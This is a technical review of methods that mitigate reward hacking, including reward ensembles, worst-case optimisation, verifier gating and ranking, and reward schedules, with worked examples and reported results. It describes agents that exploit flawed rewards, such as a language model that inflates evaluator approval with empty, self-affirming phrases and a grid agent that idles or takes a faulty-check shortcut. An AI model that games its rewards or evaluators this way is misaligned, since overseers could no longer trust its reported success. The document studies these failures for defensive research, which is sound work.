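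### Training for the worst plausible reward

The idea behind cautious aggregation rules, that a written reward is only evidence of what the designer wants, goes back to inverse reward design. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed inferring a range of possible true objectives from the written reward and the environment it was meant for. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true reward r* given a written reward r̃ is

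P(r* | r̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r*) × P(r*).

For the first factor, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the central assumption that designers are likely to choose a reward if training on it gives good results in the training environment, as measured by the true objective.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for grids without lava, and the agent later meets lava. The reward works equally well in training whether the designer considers lava harmful, harmless or useful, so all three remain possible. A risk-averse agent avoids the lava. One way to get this behaviour, described in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), is to maximise the worst-case reward in each state or over each trajectory.

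Taking the minimum over an ensemble is a rough version of inverse reward design, with a few generated functions in place of the range of possible objectives. But inverse reward design uses the fact that the designer's reward worked in training as evidence about the intended objective. An untested function from a language model doesn't provide that evidence, and several functions may leave out the same possibility.

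Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the minimum over an infinite set of rewards. They start from one proxy reward P and a reference policy. The set contains every reward that has correlation r with the proxy over the states and actions the reference policy visits, which is the condition Laidlaw and colleagues use to define a useful proxy. If all rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, every member of the set has the form

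R = rP + √(1 − r²) Z,

where Z is a part of the true reward that the proxy does not measure. The worst possible Z is low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy. Working out this worst case gives the training objective

r × E[P] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[P]²).

E[P] is the average proxy reward under the new policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. Suppose E[P] = 2 and χ² = 5. With r = 0.9, the objective is 1.8 − 0.44 = 1.36, so the true reward must improve by at least 1.36 standard deviations. With r = 0.4, the objective is 0.8 − 0.92 = −0.12, so the same change in behaviour could lower the true reward.

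This guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set and the new policy stays within states and actions that the reference policy visits. An untrained DoorKey agent rarely sees the second room, so it would be a poor reference. A policy trained on demonstrations, like the robot policies in *SEES*, would be more suitable.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on traffic control, pandemic response, glucose monitoring, a grid world about watering tomatoes, and language model training. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded speed, while the true reward depended on commuting time. Their method had better worst-case returns than the earlier method of Laidlaw and colleagues, as expected, since it optimises for the worst case. Its true returns were broadly competitive. In a more informative test, they drew 1,000 rewards at random from a set for each of the traffic and pandemic tasks. The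 new method had the highest average return and the lowest variance across a wide range of correlations. In the language model task, they tried an ensemble of reward models, which improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. The worst case is then a list of weights, which a designer can read to see where the policy is vulnerable. This version performed worse when the true reward used features that were not among the known ones. An ensemble that only varies the weights of the same components has the same weakness.

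### Discounting by disagreement

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, shrinks an action's score when estimates of its value disagree:

score = μ / [1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)].

Here μ is the average of five learned estimates of the action's long-run value, and σ_m is their standard deviation. The term σ_h is the standard deviation of the rewards given by three simulated human annotators. The coefficients λ, α and β set the strength of the discount. Singha's method combines value estimates and annotations, but a designer could apply the same formula to the scores of several reward functions.

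The main test was a six-by-six grid world with a trap that gave a reward of 4 and a goal that gave a reward of 10. Late in training, an ordinary agent visited the trap about 16 times per episode. An agent that estimated disagreement among the value estimates and among the annotators, but did not use either to discount scores, visited it 13.5 times. Discounting by disagreement among the value estimates reduced the visits to 4, discounting by disagreement among the annotators reduced them to 9, and using both reduced them to about 0.

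The experiment's design made the trap easy to detect. Singha programmed one annotator to give the trap moderately attractive rewards and another to give it highly variable ones, so the annotators disagreed strongly about it. If all three annotators had overrated the trap by the same amount, σ_h would have been zero there.

The agent's true return was still negative, at −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the ordinary agent, so it avoided the trap without clearly learning to reach the goal. Singha reports a remaining gap of 3.2 between observed and true return, but the returns reported for the method, 9.1 observed and −4.0 true, differ by 13.1.

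The formula can also favour uncertain actions when values are negative, which is common in tasks with a penalty for each step. An action worth −1 with no disagreement keeps its score of −1. If disagreement makes the denominator 2, the score rises to −0.5, so the agent prefers the more uncertain action. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement avoids this problem because it always lowers the score.

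### Evidence from training runs

Most of the direct evidence on reward ensembles comes from training language models. Coste and colleagues used a large reward model as the true objective and trained five smaller ones to imitate its preferences, using the same data for each and varying only the random seed. In one version of the experiment, they reversed 25% of the preference labels.

The first experiments used best-of-n selection, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. All three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) improved the final true score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with reversed labels. As n grew, the true score eventually fell under the mean, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty.

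With PPO, these two rules reduced reward hacking but stopped it completely only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to stop it, and performance suffered.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separate pretraining runs, with five random seeds each. The models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Training against one model increased the disagreement further, so similar test accuracy was of little use for predicting how differently the models would behave.

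Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that shared one, and both beat single reward models, but neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. Combining scores did not remove these problems because the reward models in the ensemble had similar weaknesses. By analogy, reward functions written by different language models should protect better than several sampled from one model, although the test-question results suggest that switching models may not add much variety.

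The two studies had conflicting results for the minimum. Coste and colleagues found that it worked well, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also found it better than the mean and a penalty for disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than their other rules. The reason is unclear because the experiments differ in data, models and training, but the most cautious rule is not necessarily the safest.

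Later work suggests that the quality of the reward models may matter more than the formula for combining them. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, found that model size and the starting model had the largest effects on performance. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained several specialised parts within one reward model and then merged them. In most of their comparisons, this single model led to higher "true" scores than ensembles of four ordinary reward models, whether the ensembles used the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. The true scores came from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so the larger model may share some of the smaller models' mistakes.

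Powell and colleagues provide evidence from a cooking game with sparse rewards, although they combined policies, not reward functions. They trained agents on ten different sets of reward weights and let them vote on every action. They then tested how well the group cooked with unfamiliar partners trained on other weights. On three kitchen layouts, groups with stratified weights earned 62% to 95% more sparse reward than groups whose members all trained on the same weights. With weights chosen by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain was 30% to 103%.

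These results show that varied rewards can make agents more adaptable, but not whether the method reduces reward hacking, which none of the measurements tested for. Voting on actions needs no common reward scale, since each agent has one vote. But it requires a full training run for every reward function, while an ensemble of rewards needs only one run.

Wang and colleagues' results on DoorKey-8×8 give a rough idea of how combining compares with choosing the best function. Suppose again that 58.3% of one-shot functions solve the task and the rest fail, and that a combined reward works only if most of its functions do. The probability that at least two of three functions work is

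0.583³ + 3 × 0.583² × 0.417 = 62%,

which is hardly better than using one function. With five functions, it is 65%. For choosing the best of three, the same assumption gave 93%. The comparison is unfair to ensembles if many functions fail because their bonuses are too small, since a weak function does little harm to an average. Choosing also requires trial runs and a trustworthy measure of success to compare them, whereas a designer can combine functions without either.

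A clear warning about relying on several evaluators comes from Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on school mathematics problems without showing it the correct answers. After each solution, an evaluator received the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was its log-probability of answering "Yes". At first the model evaluated its own solutions, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

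Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model learned to produce empty arguments that most of the evaluators accepted. This happened even though a single very low probability reduces the reward much more under this method than it would if the probabilities themselves were averaged. For example, if three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 0.29.

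Including some correct answers worked much better. When the researchers went back to self-evaluation and put the correct answer in 10% of the evaluation prompts, accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training. When they included it in only 1%, accuracy fell slightly.

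## Joining the verifier to dense rewards

A perfect verifier does not prevent reward hacking if the designer adds too much dense reward to it. Let V be 1 if the verifier accepts an attempt and 0 if it rejects it, and let D be the attempt's total dense reward. The simplest way to join the two is a weighted sum,

R = V + λD,

where λ sets the strength of the dense reward. A failed attempt outscores a successful one if its dense reward is higher by more than 1/λ. There are three common alternatives:

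- A gate pays dense reward only to attempts that the verifier accepts: R = V(1 + λD).
- Ranking within groups uses the dense reward only to order the accepted attempts among themselves and the rejected ones among themselves. Every accepted attempt scores higher than every rejected one.
- Dense reward in potential-based form adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step. These bonuses cancel over an episode if the potential is zero at the start and the end, so the total is V.

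The table compares them on four DoorKey attempts, again with a dense reward of 0.05 for every step the agent holds the key. The solver and the idler are from the earlier reward-flooding example. The late finisher waits with the key like the idler, but reaches the goal on step 640, the last allowed. The shortcut is the six-step attempt that exploits the faulty check with the two-cell tolerance. Rewards are discounted with γ = 0.99, except in the ranking column, which gives each attempt a single score using a formula explained below.

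| Attempt | Dense reward alone | Sum, λ = 0.1 | Sum, λ = 0.3 | Gate, λ = 0.3 | Ranking | Potential form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Idler | 4.61 | 0.46 | 1.38 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Late finisher | 4.61 | 0.46 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.05 | 0.002 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With the weighted sum, the idler outscores the solver once λ exceeds about 0.20. To find this limit, a designer must know how much dense reward a failed attempt could collect. That amount is easy to calculate for one-time bonuses but hard for rewards that repeat at every step.

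The gate and the ranking both stop the idler, but the late finisher still does better than the solver because it collects more dense reward before it succeeds. The gate also brings back the exploration problem, because an agent that has never succeeded earns nothing. It suits agents that already succeed sometimes. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) applies a gate to language models on long software tasks, counting intermediate rewards only if the model achieves the final objective, and reports higher completion rates.

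The potential form gives no extra reward to the agent that idles or the one that finishes late. But none of the four methods counts the shortcut as a failure, because they all use the verifier to determine success.

### HERO: ranking within accepted and rejected groups

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces HERO, a ranking method for training language models on mathematics. Its verifier is a program that compares the final answer with the known one. Its dense score comes from AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that rates whole solutions.

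The verifier program and the reward model have opposite weaknesses. On 750 solutions to problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically, the best program accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the right ones. With a low threshold, the reward model accepted 92% of the right answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

For each problem, HERO works as follows:

1. The language model writes a group of solutions, eight in the main experiments.
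2. The verifier divides them into accepted and rejected.
3. Within each part, HERO rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the result u.
4. A rejected solution receives −α + 2αu, and an accepted one receives 1 − β + 2βu.
5. HERO multiplies all the rewards for the problem by a weight, which is larger if the reward model's scores vary more.

Tao and colleagues call steps 2 to 4 stratified normalisation. They set α and β to 0.05 for problems with easily checked answers, so rejected solutions score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. For other problems they used 0.1. The two ranges don't overlap as long as α + β is less than 1.

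Suppose the reward model gives three rejected solutions scores of 1, 5 and 9 and two accepted ones scores of 2 and 6. HERO rescales the rejected scores to −0.05, 0 and 0.05 and the accepted scores to 0.95 and 1.05. A plain sum with λ = 1 would give the highest-scoring rejected solution 9 and the highest-scoring accepted one 7.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 problems: one with answers that are easy to check, one with answers that are hard to check, and an even mixture. They tested it on four easy-to-check benchmarks and two hard-to-check ones. On the hard-to-check benchmarks, GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. The table gives average accuracy.

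| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

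HERO had the highest average in every row. It also did so with a second model, OctoThinker-8B, where it beat the two alternatives by 2.0 to 6.8 percentage points.

Plain weighted sums did about as well as the verifier alone. With three weights, they scored 55.9% to 58.7% on the easily checked tests and 60.2% to 61.4% on HardVerify-Math, one of the two harder tests. The verifier alone scored 58.3% and 61.0%. HERO without the problem weights in step 5 scored 60.8% and 69.4%, so most of its advantage came from keeping accepted and rejected solutions apart.

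The problem weights raised these figures to 62.0% and 73.2%, but it is unclear why. HERO trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each solution's reward with the average for its group. Standard GRPO then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every reward in the group by the same number has no effect. The weights can help only in a version that omits this division. If HERO kept the division, the gain was probably due to chance.

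Tao and colleagues also trained a model using the reward model alone. On problems with hard-to-check answers, the reward model's average score rose from below 5 to over 40 within 150 training steps, while accuracy on MATH500, a standard benchmark, fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero. The results table lists 79.6% on MATH500 for this kind of training, presumably from a version of the model saved before the collapse. The reward-model baseline therefore benefited from stopping early, which requires a trusted test of accuracy. The researchers did not run the same test on HERO, and they acknowledge that a model might still exploit the reward model's remaining biases.

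### When every attempt fails

If the verifier rejects a whole group, HERO ranks the solutions by the reward model alone. Standard GRPO divides these rewards by their standard deviation, so restricting them to the range from −0.05 to 0.05 doesn't keep the reward model's influence small. For example, rewards of −0.05, 0 and 0.05 have a standard deviation of 0.041 and become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, exactly as rewards of −5, 0 and 5 would.

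In mathematics, other groups contain correct solutions that counteract an exploit, but in a sparse control task almost every group fails at first, so the agent could learn to exploit the dense score long before it succeeds. Dropping the scores for rejected attempts would also remove most of HERO's benefit. Grading rejected solutions raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on easily checked tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on harder ones, more than grading accepted solutions did.

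*VeriGate* (2026) uses step-by-step scores only when the verifier gives the algorithm nothing to learn from. When the researchers trained a model on the step scores alone, the scores rose quickly but the share of correct final answers hardly changed. With *VeriGate*'s method, both rose together. This is direct evidence that the method reduces reward hacking, though in a setting where the verifier often provides a signal.

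*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter rule for failed groups. A wrong solution can earn extra reward only if it gets full marks for sound reasoning, a supported conclusion and relevance. At least half the group must meet this standard, but if every solution meets it, none earns extra reward. The rule provides less guidance, but makes it harder for a failed attempt that merely looks good to earn reward.

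How the judge compares attempts may also matter. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a language model compares pairs of attempts that got the same verifier result on a software task, and the better ones earn a small, bounded bonus. In preliminary tests, ranking a whole group at once or marking each attempt against a checklist brought no clear improvement.

### A progress reward from a language model

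The dense score can also come from a general-purpose language model that judges how far an attempt has got. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, make such judgements more precise by using the probabilities behind them. If a judge considers 5 the most likely score, it normally answers 5, whether the probability was 55% or 95%. Their method takes the average of all possible scores, weighted by probability:

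score = Σ p(v) × v.

If the remaining probability goes to a score of 4, the two cases get 4.55 and 4.95. The method uses a 20-level scale, averages over repeated judgements (and, for some tasks, over several criteria), and rescales the result to between 0 and 1.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a correct and an incorrect attempt to speed up a database query. Over 100 trials, ordinary scores from 1 to 5 tied 88 times and favoured the correct attempt 12 times, a selection error of 0.44 when each tie counts as half an error. Averaging the five possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, reduced the error to 0.31, and using 20 levels reduced it to 0.23. As with averaging reward functions, repeating the judgement reduces random variation but not systematic bias.

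To produce a progress reward, the model scores the attempt up to step t. Calling this score ρₜ, the new reward is

rₜ = environment reward + λρₜ.

Kwok and colleagues tested this on one simulated robot task involving a ketchup bottle. They started from the pretrained robot policy π₀ and used Qwen 3.6 35B to score ten images from each attempt, with λ = 1. Without the progress reward, training needed about 1.8 times as many steps to reach success rates between 20% and 60%. The final success rate was 76% with the progress reward and 69% without it, averaged over five seeds.

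In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, and the judge compared whole solutions. The gain was much smaller, as training with the ordinary reward took about 1.1 times as many steps. The researchers rescaled the judge's scores to a standard deviation of 1 within each group of 16, then added them to the reward with a weight of 0.1. Two scores in a group can differ by at most √32, or about 5.7, before weighting and 0.57 after. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong solution in the same format can't outscore a correct one.

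In the robot experiment, only successful attempts received the progress reward by default, so the method acts as a gate. However, slow successes could still receive too much reward. Suppose the progress score ρ rises evenly from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards add up to about 27 over 100 steps and about 30 over 200, so the slower robot receives more unless the environment's own reward penalises delay. Using γρₜ₊₁ − ρₜ as the reward instead, with ρ set to zero at the start and the end, would remove this advantage.

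Kwok and colleagues did not test for reward hacking. The simulator measured the success rates, so the robot did get better at the actual task, but this was only one task, with a gate in place. Their software also allows the progress reward for failed attempts, which would be riskier. On coding tasks, the judge's score rose almost as steadily during failed attempts (rank correlation with step number of 0.77) as during successful ones (0.85).

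### Learning the dense reward from the outcome

A designer can also learn how much reward each behaviour should get. In *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes code that turns the environment's state into about five factors. For a simulated humanoid that has to stand up, these include its height and stability. GPT-4o writes several versions of the code, then combines them into one. The system runs the code on random states and returns any error messages to GPT-4o until the code works. Qu and colleagues call this self-verification, but it confirms only that the code runs, not that the factors are relevant or that the task was done.

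A neural network f then converts the factors zₜ at each step into a reward. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

(R − Σ f(zₜ))²

over recorded episodes, where R is the return the agent received at the end. The step rewards therefore have to add up to roughly the right total.

If R came from a verifier, this would help against reward flooding. Suppose the network gives a reward of 0.05 for each step on which a DoorKey agent holds the key. The idler holds it for 632 steps and collects 31.6, but its true return is 0. The squared error is about 1,000, so the next update would sharply reduce that reward. This works only if the factors distinguish idling from progress. Also, if the verifier accepted an error, R would count it as a success, and the network would learn to reward the steps that led to it.

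The method can't help an agent find its first success. If every recorded return is zero, the best fit is a reward of zero at every step.

Qu and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments. On four simulated robot tasks, they withheld the usual step rewards and gave the agent their sum at the end, so every episode gave some information. Their method beat earlier ways of dividing up such a return and, on some tasks, an agent trained on the original step rewards. On the standing-up task, the factors had an average correlation of 0.49 with the original reward, compared with 0.20 for the 376 raw state variables. They also tried adding the factors together, with a plus or minus sign for each. This worked less well, but still better than training on the final return alone. These results show that the method is good at assigning credit to individual steps, but the main experiments did not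 test whether agents could exploit it.

### An earlier method: checking a plan

*Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a verifier before training. A language model proposes a plan, and a program checks each step against the rules of the environment. If the model proposes opening the DoorKey door before taking the key, the program rejects the step and prompts the model for another. In the version for longer tasks, the potential of a state is the number of subgoals in the plan that the agent has reached.

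On three such tasks, agents guided by complete plans learned much faster than those guided by a single subgoal, and agents without guidance learned slowest. The checking program helped less consistently. On a Minecraft-style task, GPT-4o produced a valid plan only with the program's help. On a household task, Claude Haiku's plans covered every subgoal without the program but only 47% of them with it. The paper suggests that some models may plan better when they write the whole plan at once.

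For longer tasks, the paper gives the shaping reward as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor γ, so the bonuses no longer cancel if γ is below 1. For example, a DoorKey agent could earn 1 for taking the key and lose 1 for dropping it ten steps later. With γ = 0.99, the loss is discounted to 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 as of when the agent takes the key, so the agent gains about 0.10 each time it takes and drops the key.

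### Which method suits which verifier

If the verifier is trustworthy, the potential form is the safest choice for a control agent that learns from individual steps, as PPO does. It can use almost any hint, including a language model's progress score, without changing which policy is best. But it gives no guidance to an algorithm that uses only the total reward of each attempt, because the bonuses cancel out. Ranking within groups is better for such algorithms because it distinguishes between failures while keeping them below successes. A gate is simpler if the agent already succeeds fairly often, and a weighted sum is reasonable if the dense reward has a known upper limit.

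If the verifier is unreliable, the choice of how to combine it with the dense reward depends on the kind of mistake it makes. If it misses many successes, a gate makes matters worse by also withholding the dense reward from them. Ranking can still put a missed success at the top of a rejected group, and a weighted sum can still reward its progress.

False acceptances are harder to deal with, and Arunkumar and colleagues found that optimistic verifiers did more damage than pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking. The potential form preserves the verifier's mistake, so the DoorKey shortcut still outscores the solver. A weighted sum could correct the mistake if the dense reward favours the genuine solution. With the per-step bonus for holding the key, however, the solver outscores the shortcut only if λ is above about 0.24, and the idler outscores the solver once λ exceeds 0.20, so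 no value of λ prevents both exploits.

A one-time bonus of 0.2 for taking the key works better. The solver then earns 1.03, the shortcut 0.95 and the idler 0.19. An agent could still take the key and then use the shortcut, so the designer would need to reward opening the door as well. Correcting the verifier is better if the designer knows about the fault. But one-time bonuses for separately checked subtasks also offer some protection against unknown faults, because an exploit that skips the subtasks earns less than an attempt that completes them.

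## Changing the reward as the agent improves

A dense reward that teaches an agent the first steps of a task can hold it back once it has learned them. For example, the DoorKey bonus of 0.05 per step for holding the key encourages an agent wandering around the first room to pick up the key. But once the agent can reach the goal, the bonus rewards it for idling. A designer could use the bonus until the agent reliably picks up the key, then train on the success check alone.

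The simplest way to change the reward as the agent improves is to follow a fixed schedule. *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) describes a schedule for λ, the weight of a learned dense reward. The weight is zero while the learned reward is still inaccurate, rises to 1, and later returns to zero because this dense reward changes which policy is best.

*Planner-R1* (2025) trains language models to write plans, using a reward that changes over three stages. The model first earns partial credit for each constraint its plan satisfies, then credit for whole categories of constraints, and finally a reward only if the plan satisfies every constraint. A perfect plan earns the maximum at every stage, so the best behaviour never changes. The DoorKey bonus lacks this property, which makes the timing of the switch more important.

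### Why early comparisons mislead

A designer who wants to use data to decide when to change the reward has to compare rewards during training, which is hard while the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose two copies of an agent train briefly on different rewards, after which one succeeds in 0.1% of episodes and the other in 0.3%. If each copy is tested on 200 episodes, the better one has more successes only 39% of the time. The copies tie about 50% of the time, usually at zero, and the worse one has more successes the remaining 11% of the time. If the success rates were 10% and 30%, the better copy would almost always have more successes.

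More test episodes would reduce this noise, but even a real early lead may not last. One reward may help the agent learn the first steps quickly and then stop helping, while a slower one leads to the complete solution.

### Comparing rewards from one checkpoint

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, propose a procedure for deciding when such comparisons are trustworthy:

1. Save a checkpoint of the agent during training. It includes the policy, the optimiser's state and the critic, the learned estimate of future reward that PPO uses to judge actions.
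2. Make one copy of the checkpoint for each candidate reward.
3. Train each copy for L more steps on its own reward.
4. Score all the copies on the same measure of the task. The margin is the winner's lead over the runner-up.
5. Repeat the comparison several times, then do the same at later checkpoints.
6. If one reward wins consistently from the first reliable comparison onwards, use it throughout. If a later winner consistently replaces an early one, switch between them. Otherwise, do not switch.

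The copies share a starting point, so differences in earlier exploration cannot favour one reward. A comparison counts as reliable if the same reward wins at least 75% of the repeats and the lower 95% confidence limit of the margin is above 0.01. The reported agreement rates are all multiples of a quarter, which suggests four repeats. If three candidates were equally good, at least three of four repeats would still agree by chance a third of the time, so the margin requirement is needed as a further check.

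With M checkpoints, K candidates and L training steps per copy, the extra training is of order M·K·L steps. Four checkpoints, three candidates and 200 steps per copy come to 2,400 steps, or 9,600 with four repeats. The method therefore suits small sets of candidates. On the main test task, the comparisons took 29 minutes with three candidates and 98 minutes with ten. With ten, they identified the best candidate only half the time.

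That task is FrankaCabinet, in which a simulated robot arm has to open a cabinet. No comparison at step 500 was reliable. Copies trained for 200 or 400 steps gave their first reliable result at step 1,000, and copies trained for 50 or 100 steps gave theirs at step 1,500. None of the comparisons at step 2,000 were reliable, so reliability did not simply increase with competence.

The winner also depended on the length of the trial. At step 1,500, one reward won in trials of 50 and 100 steps and another won in trials of 400 steps, and all three results counted as reliable. A reward that wins consistently may therefore be the best only for the next 50 steps.

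### What the warm-up gained

Wu and colleagues compared agents trained from the start on a reward faithful to the task with agents that first warmed up on a dense beginner's reward. The table gives averages over eight seeds. Peak success is the highest score at any point in training, and final success is the score at the end.

| Training | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
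| The same, with extra training equal to the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| 50-step warm-up | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| 100-step warm-up | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Extra training closed about 70% of the gap in peak success but did not help agents keep what they had learned. Agents that trained on the beginner's reward throughout reached a peak success of only 0.013, averaged over five seeds. Matching the scale of the task reward to that of the beginner's reward raised peak success only to 0.235, so a difference in scale does not explain most of the gain.

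Results varied widely between seeds. With the task reward alone, four of the eight runs never exceeded a success rate of 0.03, while the best reached 0.69. Peak success was higher with the 50-step warm-up on five seeds and lower on three. A permutation test gave p = 0.305, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

The comparisons were supposed to determine when the warm-up should end, but none was reliable before step 1,000. The successful warm-up ended at step 50, so reliable comparisons could not have identified that point. Wu and colleagues chose the schedule using three seeds and tested it on the other five, where peak success averaged 0.394, compared with 0.259 for the task reward alone. This is some evidence for a short warm-up, but hardly any that the comparisons can determine its length.

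Switching automatically during training worked worse. Three simple rules for choosing rewards based on recent comparisons gave average peaks of 0.05 to 0.11, lower than without switching.

### Candidates written by a language model

Wu and colleagues also tested two families of rewards written by language models, one lightly curated and one minimally filtered. With eight seeds each, the 50-step warm-up raised peak success from 0.145 to 0.207 in the curated family and from 0.211 to 0.639 in the minimally filtered one.

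The best schedule was hard to identify in advance. For the minimally filtered family, the warm-up did best on the three seeds used for selection and then averaged 0.800 on the other five. For the curated family, training without a warm-up did best on the selection seeds, although the warm-up did better across all eight. The paper reports the result of that choice as 0.298 in one place and 0.125 in another, without explaining the difference.

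A change of winner during training was also a poor predictor of whether a warm-up would help. The winner changed in 87.5% of cases in the curated family, where the warm-up helped little, and in 50% of cases in the other family, where it helped a lot. Two families are too few to establish a pattern.

Other tasks gave even less reason to switch. On BallBalance, where the agent must keep a ball on a table, every schedule reached the maximum score. On FrankaCubeStack, a sparse manipulation task, no method averaged more than 0.003 over three seeds, which is too low for a useful comparison. Warm-ups did not reliably improve results on two further tasks, one of which involved a running robot.

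### Three ways to switch

Changing the reward makes the critic's predictions wrong. In DoorKey, a critic trained with a bonus of 0.05 for every step the agent holds the key will predict returns that are far too high once the bonus is removed. The agent then earns less than predicted even when it acts well, so training may discourage useful actions until the critic's predictions adjust to the new reward.

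Wu and colleagues tested three responses. The first replaces the reward and lets the critic adjust. The second also uses the old critic's estimates as the potential Φ in potential-based shaping, which gives the agent some guidance from its earlier training. The third keeps the policy but resets the critic to random values. Each cell in the table gives peak and final success, averaged over eight seeds.

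| Switch at step | Replace the reward | Shape with the old critic | Reset the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.185 / 0.120 | 0.226 / 0.089 | 0.296 / 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.018 / 0.015 | 0.061 / 0.060 | 0.258 / 0.142 |
| 1,000 | 0.419 / 0.078 | 0.310 / 0.127 | 0.328 / 0.147 |

Resetting the critic gave the best final success at the two later switches, but it made the critic much less stable. The critic's largest values reached 2.4 to 3.1, compared with 0.5 to 1.3 under the other methods. Shaping with the old critic depends on how much that critic has learned, and after only 50 steps its estimates may be mostly noise.

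These results also cast doubt on the main comparison. Replacing the reward at step 50 gave a peak of 0.389 in the main comparison but 0.185 in this experiment, with eight seeds in each. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which is larger than the warm-up's reported gain of 0.174.

### ORSO: dividing training time between rewards

*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats reward choice as an online selection problem. GPT-4 writes several reward functions, each with its own policy. In every round, the system picks one function, trains its policy for up to a hundredth of a normal training run and evaluates that policy on the task reward. At the end, it returns the best policy.

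The choice in each round has to balance two risks. Training only the early leader may miss a better function that starts slowly, while training all of them equally wastes time on bad ones. The selection rule that worked best on average picks the function with the smallest value of

d × √n,

where n is the number of rounds the function has already had. The coefficient d starts out equal for all functions and doubles when a function's average result falls clearly behind the best. A function with d = 1 after 36 rounds and one with d = 2 after 9 rounds both have a value of 6. One doubling therefore reduces a function's share of training to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, but a slow starter still gets some.

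Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated control tasks. At the largest budget, equal to 15 full training runs, ORSO scored 56% higher on the task reward than the simpler method of training every candidate to completion. It matched the performance of human-written rewards about as quickly as the simpler method did with eight times as many graphics processors.

ORSO's mathematical guarantee assumes that, given equal training, the best reward function leads at every stage, so it does not cover cases where an early leader stalls and another function overtakes it. ORSO also trains each policy on the same reward throughout, so it cannot find two rewards that work only when used in sequence. The selection rules that failed on FrankaCabinet were simpler than ORSO, and Wu and colleagues do not present them as a test of ORSO.

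### ROSKA: passing on the policy

An earlier system, ROSKA, changes the reward and keeps part of what the agent has learned. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, had GPT-4o write new reward functions in five rounds. Instead of training from scratch on every function, as Eureka does, ROSKA starts from a mixture of the best previous policy and random parameters:

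θ = α × θ_best + (1 − α) × θ_random.

The random part is included because a fully trained network can be slow to learn from a different reward. For each reward function, the system runs 12 short trials to find a good value of α, which sets how much of the old policy to keep. On a task where a humanoid robot has to run, keeping none of the old policy scored 7.24, keeping half scored 8.13 and keeping all of it scored 6.24, while searching for the proportion scored 9.10. On a task where a robot hand turns an object, keeping all of the old policy scored 21.58 and keeping none scored 9.56, so no fixed proportion suits every task.

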